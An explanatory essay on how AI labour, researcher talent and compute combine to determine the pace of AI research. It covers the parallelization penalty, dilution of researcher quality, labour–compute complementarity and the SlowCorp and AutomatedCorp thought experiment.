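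AI could increase research labour by supplying more researchers or ones who think faster. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do the work of ten ordinary colleagues one task at a time, without meetings or accidentally duplicated work. The fast researcher can also finish ten steps that each depend on the last in the time one step used to take, which ten people working side by side cannot do. Ten times the speed is therefore equivalent to ten times the labour, whatever λ is. To get the same increase by hiring, a company would need 27 times as many people if λ is 0.7, and 316 times as many if λ is 0.4.

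In a scenario from Forethought's model, AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and a labour exponent of 0.5, the extra numbers make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a total of about 15. The same 900-fold increase in labour would give a factor of only 7.7 if it came entirely from extra researchers, and 30 if it came entirely from speed. A forecast of total AI labour is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the split between numbers and speed.

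*Slow corporations* makes a similar comparison. Greenblatt guesses that a company with 50 times as many researchers, all of them world-class and thinking 50 times as fast, would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as a normal one. A reader thought a factor of 10 was more likely, because large projects are hard to manage and some steps take a fixed amount of time. Someone replied that even with λ at 0.4, the extra researchers would be worth a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase from faster thinking. By this estimate, most of the gain comes from speed, so assuming that extra researchers help less would reduce it only moderately.

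Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments on chips that are no faster than before, researchers who think ten times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast. They could work on something else while they wait, but the project's next step still depends on the result. A single fast thinker also lacks the variety of backgrounds that ten people would bring to a problem.

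### Why a constant penalty cannot hold forever

Adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast, although the formula N^λ implies that it can for any λ above zero. If λ is 0.7, for example, the formula predicts that a factory with 5.5 million times as many engineers working on a problem would get a year's worth of improvements in ten minutes. Trammell uses a robot factory to show why this can't be right. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because someone has to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, and it will probably take several rounds of this before the factory makes robots any faster.

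Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and put the results back together. For a factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI, Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents so that one project can make use of more compute. At any moment, usable research effort is whichever is smaller:

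usable effort = min(R, P)

R is the raw research input, and P is the amount of it that current parallelization technology can handle. R and P are perfect complements (σ = 0), so once R exceeds P, increasing R has no effect until P rises.

Suppose P allows for up to 20 times today's research labour, and λ is 0.7 until that limit is reached. A tenfold team then does 5.0 times as much useful work, as in the table. A hundredfold team does only 8.1 times as much, rather than the 25 times given by the simple formula, because it can use only a fifth of its people. A company that had seen only the tenfold increase couldn't know that the limit existed.

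Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations need the results of earlier ones. Training a model is a long series of small adjustments, and each starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they can shorten each experiment only so far. Shortening it further takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

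The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate their work. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the promising directions among themselves without duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Finding better ways to coordinate is itself a research problem, so it is subject to the same limits.

Copies of an AI model should be able to coordinate much more easily than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education or weeks of settling in, and can share code and experiment records directly. They also don't leave to start rival companies. A growing field has to hire less able people, but additional copies are as able as the first. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work at once, though that number would still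 be limited.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed about it. In the example of the 100 ideas, suppose that every copy considers only the same 20 promising. A hundred copies picking at random will then test about 20 different ideas, whereas a hundred independent people would have tested 63. Telling each copy what the others are testing prevents duplicate tests, but the copies still won't consider the other 80 ideas. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, by training the copies differently or letting them learn from different experience, though today's copies vary much less.

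The factory example shows that λ cannot stay constant at every scale, since some steps have to follow others and each takes time. It doesn't show whether the limit lies at ten times today's research effort or a million times. Past growth doesn't help much to locate the limit either. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the supply of research, so the limit would seldom have shown up in the data. The sharp cut-off is a simplification. In the example with 100 ideas, the gains fade gradually as the number of researchers grows, and something similar would probably happen in a real organisation.

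Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises either, and whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating depends partly on that. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see where the extra agents stop helping. That point could differ greatly between problems. Agents improving a small program can test a change in minutes, so difficulty coordinating may hold them back, while agents improving the largest models may spend most of their time waiting for training runs.

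## How much do talent and experience matter?

In the formula L = N · q, the average quality of researchers, q, combines innate ability, research taste and experience, which a company acquires in different ways. Some people have more innate ability, which lets them learn faster or keep more of a problem in mind. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Experience includes knowing how large training runs tend to fail and which promising ideas people have already tried without success.

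Experience takes time to build. If a company's staff grows 2.5-fold a year, the middle of the range for leading AI developers, 60% of its people have been there for less than a year even if nobody leaves, and the average tenure is about 13 months. A company that wants people with ten years of practice has to hire them from elsewhere, which spreads what they know but adds nothing to the field's total experience. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), top researchers also carry trade secrets, including the results of experiments that a rival would have to spend a fortune to repeat. The company is therefore hiring them partly for information, which saves it some experiments once, while their skill would improve all its later experiments.

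### Skill and luck in scientific careers

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate skill from luck. They took 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted the citations that each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues therefore described the citations of a paper as

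citations = Q · p

where p is the potential of the project and Q is a factor specific to the scientist. Everyone draws p from the same distribution, so it represents luck. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10, 3.3 and 1.5.

Luck varied much more than Q. The spreads that Sinatra and colleagues estimated imply that a physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations from the same project as the median physicist, while a project at the 99th percentile of luck gets about 9.4 times as many as the median project. Differences in Q explain less than a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of citations between single papers. They matter more over a career, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out while Q stays the same. Ranking physicists by Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

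Q hardly changed with experience. For 95% of physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their work by no more than chance would produce. The best did, however, publish almost three times as many papers per year later in their careers as they had earlier. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of people's research declines over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able authors keep publishing for longer.

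These results suggest that experience isn't the main ingredient of good research, but both studies start with a scientist's first paper, after years of training, and the main sample leaves out physicists who left early. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. According to the summary *Recent review article on Science*, early stars and the best adults were mostly different people, and the best adults reached their peak gradually, after practising in several disciplines. If the same is true of AI research, a company can't simply pick out the best future researchers at 20, and it may have to wait years for them.

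Other methods find much larger gaps between researchers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used a survey asking professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who expect to achieve more with an extra dollar or hour should be willing to give up more salary for it, so their answers show how productive they think they are. By this measure, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th within broad fields, and about 29 times as productive with narrower fields and other controls. The same ratio for Q is only 3.2.

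Part of the difference is that Q covers only citations per paper, while the survey covers everything a researcher produces. Bertolotti and colleagues also call their figures plausible upper bounds. The professors were judging themselves on hypothetical offers, and the method can't separate ability from advantages built up over time, such as a good reputation.

### What papers and citations leave out

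How unequal researchers look depends heavily on whether one counts citations or papers. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd used the model from the physics study to calculate that the top 1% of scientists with long careers get about 7% of all citations but write only 4% of papers. That 4% is close to the 3.7% of output that the top 1% produce in jobs such as cooking.

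Neither citation counts nor paper counts come close to measuring what a company would want to know about a researcher. Citations can snowball because people cite papers that others already cite, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) notes. Counting papers gives a minor variation the same weight as the Transformer. Companies keep much of their best work secret, so some of the most useful AI researchers may have published little. Publication records also omit contributions such as talking a team out of a bad experiment.

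Output also depends on resources. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in scientific output to differences in productivity, and the rest to differences in funding, research time and how heavily the work relies on funding. In AI, a researcher with ten times as many chips will probably get better results, even without better judgement.

Economists have tried to learn how much leading scientists matter by studying what happens when one dies unexpectedly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found in *Superstar Extinction* that collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. Later work by Azoulay and others, described in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), found that collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's field after the death, but other scientists published 8% more, and an unusually large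 share of those papers became highly cited. Many of these other scientists had not worked in the field before, so the star may have been keeping outsiders away.

These modest numbers measure a star's effect on other people and leave out the star's own output, so there could still be large gaps in skill. The deaths do suggest that a field can partly replace even its best people. A single AI company may find this harder, because the outsiders with fresh ideas might work for a competitor.

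### What AI companies pay for

Epoch AI estimates that pay in AI research ranges from around $50,000 a year for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for the best-paid people at leading companies. Most of their colleagues earn about $1 million. In 2025 and 2026, news outlets reported that Meta had offered pay packages of $100 million to hire researchers away from OpenAI.

A 600-fold gap in pay can come from a much smaller gap in skill. Epoch AI attributes this to the superstar effect, described by the economist Sherwin Rosen. A small advantage in skill becomes very valuable when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly less skilled people together can't replace that person. If better models are worth $10 billion a year to a company, a researcher who adds 0.3% to that value is worth $30 million a year.

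Research taste fits this description. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as productive, but the company can't get the third insight any other way. Pay is therefore a poor guide to q. Companies also pay for management skills and trade secrets, and may overpay if they believe they are in a race.

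The AI Futures Project's forecasting model assumes that a researcher whose taste is three standard deviations above the median, about one in 740, has research ideas 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, put the gap between a company's best and median researchers at about threefold. The newer model also assumes that every further three standard deviations multiply the quality of ideas by 3.7 again. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would then have ideas about 50 times as good, or somewhat less, because the model caps taste.

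The evidence for this is thin. A survey with 12 responses fits the exponential pattern within the human range, and nobody has seen a researcher far outside that range. The figure of 3.7 is at least plausible, since a physicist three standard deviations above the median has a Q about 4.0 times as high. But citations per paper are a poor measure of progress per experiment, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

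### Hiring the best first

If researchers differ a lot and a company hires the best ones first, every expansion lowers the average. Suppose quality follows a Pareto law with exponent 2, which means that people twice as good are four times as rare. The nth-best researcher then has a quality of

q(n) = q(1) / √n

The fourth-best researcher is half as good as the best, and the hundredth-best is a tenth as good. Together, the top N researchers are equivalent to about 2√N copies of the best one, so a team of 100 is equivalent to about 20 copies of its best member, and a team of 1,000 to about 63. Increasing the staff tenfold therefore gives 3.2 times the labour and lowers average quality by two thirds.

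For other exponents α (alpha), and for a talent pool of size M that is much larger than the company, the total is

L ∝ M^(1/α) · N^(1−1/α)

Bertolotti and colleagues found exponents of about 2 to 3 among the most productive professors. With an exponent of 3 and a fixed pool of talent, ten times the staff gives 4.6 times the quality-adjusted labour. The two exponents in the formula add up to 1, so there is no dilution if the pool grows as fast as the staff. AI has attracted many able people from other fields, which has probably offset some of the dilution. Greenblatt guessed that headcount tripled each year while quality-adjusted labour doubled, which would correspond to an exponent of 2.7 if the pool were fixed.

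Data on output also show dilution directly. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Time*, found that for three decades the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's research and the top 10% produced almost half. The top 10% therefore had ten times as many people as the top 1% but produced almost five times as much. In many ordinary jobs, 80,000 Hours estimates that the top 1% produce 3 to 4% of output and the top 10% about a quarter.

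| Population | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Output from ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto law with exponent 2 | 10% | 32% | 3.2× |
| Polish scientists | 10% | almost 50% | almost 5× |
| Many ordinary jobs | 3–4% | about 25% | 6–8× |

Dilution is probably milder in practice than in the Pareto example, because companies can't perfectly identify the best people to hire first. The Polish figures rank people by their eventual output, which depends partly on luck. Daniel and Todd find that past citations predict later citations and awards, and that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics, but none of these predictions is close to perfect. A company that picks less accurately starts with a weaker team, so its average quality falls less as it grows.

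Dilution is easy to confuse with the parallelization penalty. If labour grows with the square root of headcount only because later hires are less able, a study that counts heads will find the same pattern as if everyone were equally able and λ were 0.5. If dilution at N^0.5 is combined with a true λ of 0.7, the study will find an exponent of 0.35. Ten times the staff will then do 2.2 times the work, while ten times as many equally good researchers would do 5.0 times the work. An exponent estimated from human headcounts is therefore probably too pessimistic for AI researchers, whose quality doesn't fall as their number rises.

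### Are researchers getting harder to find?

A decline in researchers' average ability may also explain some of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues documented. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that researchers' share of the American labour force has tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people go to college. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, the newcomers must be less able on average.

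Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability, so they infer it from earnings. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal, as one would expect if the profession now draws on a wider range of people. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, so although the share of workers who are researchers tripled, ability-adjusted research labour per worker in the economy rose only about 1.5-fold. The newest version of their paper, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, covers 1960 to 2021 and attributes half of the decline in research productivity to this change in who becomes a researcher.

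Selection lowers research productivity only while research takes up a growing share of the workforce, whereas a low φ lowers it for as long as knowledge grows. A study that attributes the whole decline to φ therefore makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating the two effects multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85. In their growth model, this is equivalent to multiplying the returns to research, r, by the same factor, so an estimate of 0.6 would become 1.1. That correction is for the whole American economy, and the right one for AI could be larger or smaller.

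The weak point of the 49% estimate is that it infers ability from earnings. If the superstar effect turns small gaps in ability into large gaps in pay, the true decline in ability is smaller. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) therefore also look at patents. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for grant year.

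Lower ability is only one possible reason. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, argued in 2009 that the burden of knowledge grows over time, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People therefore train for longer or specialise more narrowly, so new inventors could achieve less in their first ten years even if they were as able as their predecessors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that their patent data can't rule this out. Better selection of researchers wouldn't reduce the burden of knowledge, which would keep growing even if the number of researchers didn't.

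### Copies of the best researcher

AI systems doing research would avoid both problems, because copies of a model all have the same skill and knowledge. In the Pareto example with exponent 2, a thousand people contribute as much as about 63 people who are each as good as the best of them. A thousand copies of an AI system as good as that best person would contribute about 16 times as much, before any parallelization penalty. The range of human talent also changes slowly, whereas the research taste of AI systems may improve with each new model.

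All of this depends on how good the copied researcher is. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can only reach the lower branches. If agents can find a share h of all possible improvements, and no humans help, the share still undiscovered is

h · e^(−a) + (1 − h)

where a is the amount of effort by agents. With h = 0.3, one unit of effort finds 19% of the improvements and two units find 26%, but no number of copies will ever find more than 30%. In this model, ten researchers of low skill can't replace one of high skill, so multiplying N by q is the wrong way to count labour. Only a better model, which raises h, makes the remaining improvements accessible.

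Their evidence comes from work up to early 2026. In one project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. The gains were real and Karpathy had missed them, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible, Muon, a new training method devised by people, cut the time by 21%. Two changes by AI systems saved about 1% each. Newer models can probably reach higher, but the size of h for the largest training runs is unknown.

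Direct tests of taste also show a gap, though they are hard to interpret. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than guessing. The paper estimates that human experts would score 77%, but only on these pairs, which were selected because they had a clear favourite. When researchers first judged the proposals independently, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Either good taste is rarer than researchers think, or it doesn't show in a written proposal. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation to think, so more inference compute may improve a model's taste somewhat.

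Skill across a whole research project is even harder to test. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, consists of small, isolated problems, such as training GPT-2 further. Real projects can involve millions of lines of code, goals that are hard to measure and a lot of coordination between people. Even on RE-Bench, Cunningham and Shetty see roughly the apple-picking pattern, in which agents progress faster than people at first but level off at a worse result. Those results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may keep making progress for longer before they level off.

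## Can more or better researchers make up for limited compute?

AI researchers can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work, so they need compute to test it. Skilled researchers need fewer experiments for each useful result, so skill can replace some compute. The more it can replace, the more a company with limited chips would gain from abundant labour.

### What companies spend on chips and staff

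Press reports put OpenAI's salaries for 2024 at about $700 million and its research compute at $1 billion. The compute figure is probably too low, because OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes it used two years, which would mean the company spent about $2 billion. Another $3 billion went to what OpenAI called training. Most of that probably paid for work other than final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimate cost only about $500 million.

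OpenAI spent between $1.40 and $6.40 on compute for development work other than final training runs for every dollar it spent on salaries. If an input's Cobb-Douglas exponent equals its share of spending, the exponent on compute is between 0.59 and 0.87. The salaries include those of people who do no research, and excluding them would raise both estimates of the exponent.

Epoch AI has collected figures for three other companies. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' stock exchange documents, and the Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year.

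| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Compute per dollar of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion | $7.10 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least $1.40 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

The compute column includes final training runs, and Anthropic's $2.9 billion includes costs other than staff.

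Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show whether research compute has grown faster than the payroll.

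### What researchers at AI companies expect

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company where each employee is replaced by 30 equally skilled AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. The copies run on extra chips, and the company's other compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The interviewers asked each researcher how long one of their own projects would have taken under these conditions, and how quickly the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years.

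Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up. Their estimates work out as follows:

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for 3 years' progress, 2–2.5× for 10, 3× for 30 |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× for 5 years' progress |
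| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× for 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' progress, 2.5–3.3× for 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× for 3 years' progress, 5–10× for 10 |

Forethought summarises this as a range of 2 to 20, which corresponds to almost all the disputed values of σ. With equal weights on labour and compute and no parallelization penalty, 900 times the labour multiplies the pace by 2 if ρ is −1, by 4.8 if ρ is −0.4, and by 20 if ρ is about −0.07.

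Researcher 4 estimated a smaller speed-up over longer periods, as one would expect if compute is a bottleneck. Ten years of progress at the ordinary pace come with ten years of additional chips, but a company that makes the same progress in three or four years has far fewer additional chips to work with. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow instead. One interviewee thought that a new approach as important as the Transformer would probably arrive within 3 to 10 years, and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

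Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect AI to progress relatively quickly.

### The case for a low ceiling

A more precise argument that compute would hold back abundant labour uses estimates of σ from other industries. In a post that Forethought quotes, writers at Epoch AI acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research. But they argued that labour and capital are often complements elsewhere in the economy, and that this should inform guesses about AI. They cited a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which put σ in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research were similar, they concluded, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold.

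A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43. With equal weights, this means the pace of progress could never exceed five times today's, however much labour a company added. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's response, rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. Economists' estimates of ρ reportedly range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI's writers inferred a limit on the total gain from a limit on the pace. One possible explanation is that extra labour becomes less valuable as labour becomes abundant. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, another 1% of labour raises the pace by only 0.27%, compared with 0.5% at the start. Each improvement then speeds up the next one about half as much, which could be enough to end the acceleration.

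Davidson thinks estimates of σ from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research, partly because they come from small changes in the mix of labour and capital. Most also measure what happens soon after such a change, and longer-run estimates are higher. Charles Jones has suggested that a business with many new workers has to use its old production methods at first, but later invents methods that suit the new mix. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. That seems too optimistic if they have to test the new methods, because the experiments would run no faster than before.

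A harder objection to answer is that AI research has several routes to the same goal. An AI team can learn about large models from small ones, whereas a washing machine factory can't save on equipment by making very small washing machines. The team can also work on data, or on the software that surrounds a finished model. In the CES formula with a negative ρ, compute is essential, but a company can choose whichever route needs the least of it. The ceiling on progress holds only if every route runs short of compute.

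Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, even with unlimited superintelligent labour, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Davidson therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The interviews give this only mixed support. A ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3, at which 900 times the labour makes progress 6.7 times as fast. Three of the five researchers expected a smaller speed-up than 6.7 times over the longest period they considered.

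However, the copies in the interviews were only as skilled as today's staff, and skill may matter more than numbers. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company where everyone is as good as its best employee with one where everyone is as good as its median employee. Their median guess was that the first would make progress six times as fast. That is about the largest gain possible from unlimited labour if ρ = −0.4, and it wouldn't require anyone more skilled than people who already exist.

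### Would the formula have worked in the past?

Ryan Greenblatt objects that the same reasoning would have given absurd answers when computers were weak. The CES formula treats labour and compute symmetrically. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, it implies that a company with today's researchers, whose only computer was a person with an abacus, could become at most 5.7 times as fast if given unlimited compute. Modern chips would obviously help far more than that.

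Davidson replies that nobody would give the two inputs equal weights in that case, because the company's researchers would have almost nothing to do while extra compute would be extremely valuable. The weight on compute would be close to 1, so the ceiling on gains from compute would be enormous. Davidson thinks equal weights are reasonable today because companies spend heavily on both inputs.

Greenblatt's historical version is harder to rebut. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, helped start the current boom in neural networks. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after it. Research labour grew perhaps a hundredfold, after adjusting for skill and the parallelization penalty.

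If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute have equal weights today, 1% more labour in 2012 would have raised the pace of progress by only 0.004%, so hiring researchers would have been almost pointless. If the weights were equal in 2012 instead, 1% more compute today would raise the pace by only 0.004%, and companies would be wasting billions on experiments. Neither result is believable. At ρ = −0.1 the figure is 0.2%, which is much more plausible. Davidson found this a convincing reason to put ρ above −0.2, if the input is raw compute.

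Company budgets seem to support Greenblatt as well. When two inputs are complements, a company should spend a smaller share of its budget on the one that gets cheaper. With σ at 0.7, a hundredfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages should cut spending on compute relative to labour about fourfold. Greenblatt thinks AI companies have clearly not been shifting their budgets away from compute.

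### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to judge how much a company would gain from more labour by asking how much it would lose with less. They imagine three companies, each with the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
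| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | what a leading company gets when it hires quickly | as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast, while SlowCorp's week represents a year in which researchers think about 50 times more slowly. Some training runs could never finish in a week, but that limit isn't meant to be part of the comparison.

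Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match SlowCorp's total progress, which would mean that its better, faster and larger workforce speeds up progress at least 10 times. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much working time as NormalCorp, about the same ratio as between NormalCorp and SlowCorp, and the increase in staff is proportionally larger. AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least another 10 times faster, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at about the amount companies have now.

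A compute bottleneck would explain why losing labour slows a company more than gaining labour speeds it up. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ = −0.4, a company that loses 90% of its labour becomes 4.1 times slower, but one that gets ten times the labour becomes only 2.4 times faster. A hundredfold cut makes it 25 times slower, while a hundredfold increase makes it 3.9 times faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling should therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only moderately well. The slowdown and speedup would be equal under Cobb-Douglas, but whether Cobb-Douglas applies is the point in dispute.

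Greenblatt answers that aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people could use the same argument to conclude that labour was about to stop helping at their own level, and they would be wrong. Davidson points out that researchers at AI companies constantly ask for more chips, while the aliens wouldn't, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the ones they had. The researchers' requests are good evidence that compute is scarce today, but they don't show that labour is about to stop helping. The salaries that AI companies offer suggest that the companies don't think it is.

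The comparison also depends on how much time the companies have had to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each employee, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. If SlowCorp suddenly had to use today's research methods, it would probably struggle. If it had always had few, slow researchers, it would have automated far more of its testing and would lose less. AutomatedCorp could also adapt, by developing methods that use a lot of thought and few chips, so it should gain more than it would from a sudden change.

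### Are large experiments the scarce input?

Davidson's best defence of the bottleneck is to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, such as runs that use 1% as much compute as the largest training run. This greatly weakens the AlexNet argument, because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Davidson guesses that the number of such experiments a company can run has fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective labour has risen about tenfold. If the weights were equal at the start, the number of experiments stayed the same and ρ is −0.4, then 1% more labour today would add 0.28% to the pace and 1% more experiments would add 0.72%. A company in that position would want more of both, as AI companies do.

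The budgets also make sense on this view. Chips have become cheaper, but each useful experiment now needs so many more of them that companies have to spend more to run as many experiments as before.

Denain and Wu's figures give a rough upper limit on how many experiments a company could run. OpenAI could have run about 940 in 2024 if each had cost 1% of its spending on final training runs and all its other development compute had gone to them. The same calculation gives about 340 for MiniMax and 710 for Z.ai. The real numbers must be lower, because some of the money went to synthetic data and unreleased models.

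People who train large models report that small tests mislead them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of GPT-4.5 and described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some methods may work only once a model is capable enough. For example, training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have done little for GPT-2. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, considers whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones a crux in the debate about AI that improves itself.

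Davidson nevertheless doubts the near-frontier argument. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the field can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. But labour grew at the same time and could have made up for the loss. A leading company that spends more each year could also have kept running as many large experiments as before, even if the world ran fewer.

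Greenblatt's stronger reply is that a company can choose a smaller final training run. If that run uses about 10^25 arithmetic operations, a thousand times fewer than the company's computing power allows, the company can run a thousand times as many experiments close to that scale. Greenblatt equates the lost training compute with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If the extra experiments made research ten times as fast, the company would make up for the lost compute in about five months.

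This wouldn't work if the important ideas only showed their value in larger models. But 10^25 operations is within Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI presumably used as the base for its first reasoning models. Researchers can use models of that size to study both methods that would have failed on GPT-2. The near-frontier version fits the past better than raw compute does, but it is less convincing about a future with abundant labour, because companies would then have good reason to do their research on smaller models.

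### How skill saves compute

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about how much compute better research practice could save. One thought eliminating bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while two others put the speedup at a factor of 2 to 5. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5% to tenfold. Multiplying Researcher 3's lowest estimates for the different improvements gives a 400-fold speedup, but Researcher 3 expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast, so the gains must overlap.

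Choosing better experiments is the most direct way for researchers to make up for limited compute. One interviewee thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, and a company has 200 ideas but enough chips to test only 20. The best 20 are worth about 2.8 times as much as 20 picked at random. More labour could extend the list to 2,000 ideas, which would help only if somebody could recognise the good ones. The best 20 on that list would be worth about 8.6 times as much as a random 20.

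Another interviewee argued that noise in experimental results limits how well anyone can choose, and that many people already choose well. If so, today's researchers already have part of the 2.8-fold gain, so even perfect judgement would add less than the example suggests.

Better experimental design also helps. An experiment can run without errors and still be useless because it answers the wrong question, and one interviewee expected a significant gain from avoiding such mistakes. Teams usually find ordinary coding errors in small runs before starting a large one, which limits the compute those errors waste.

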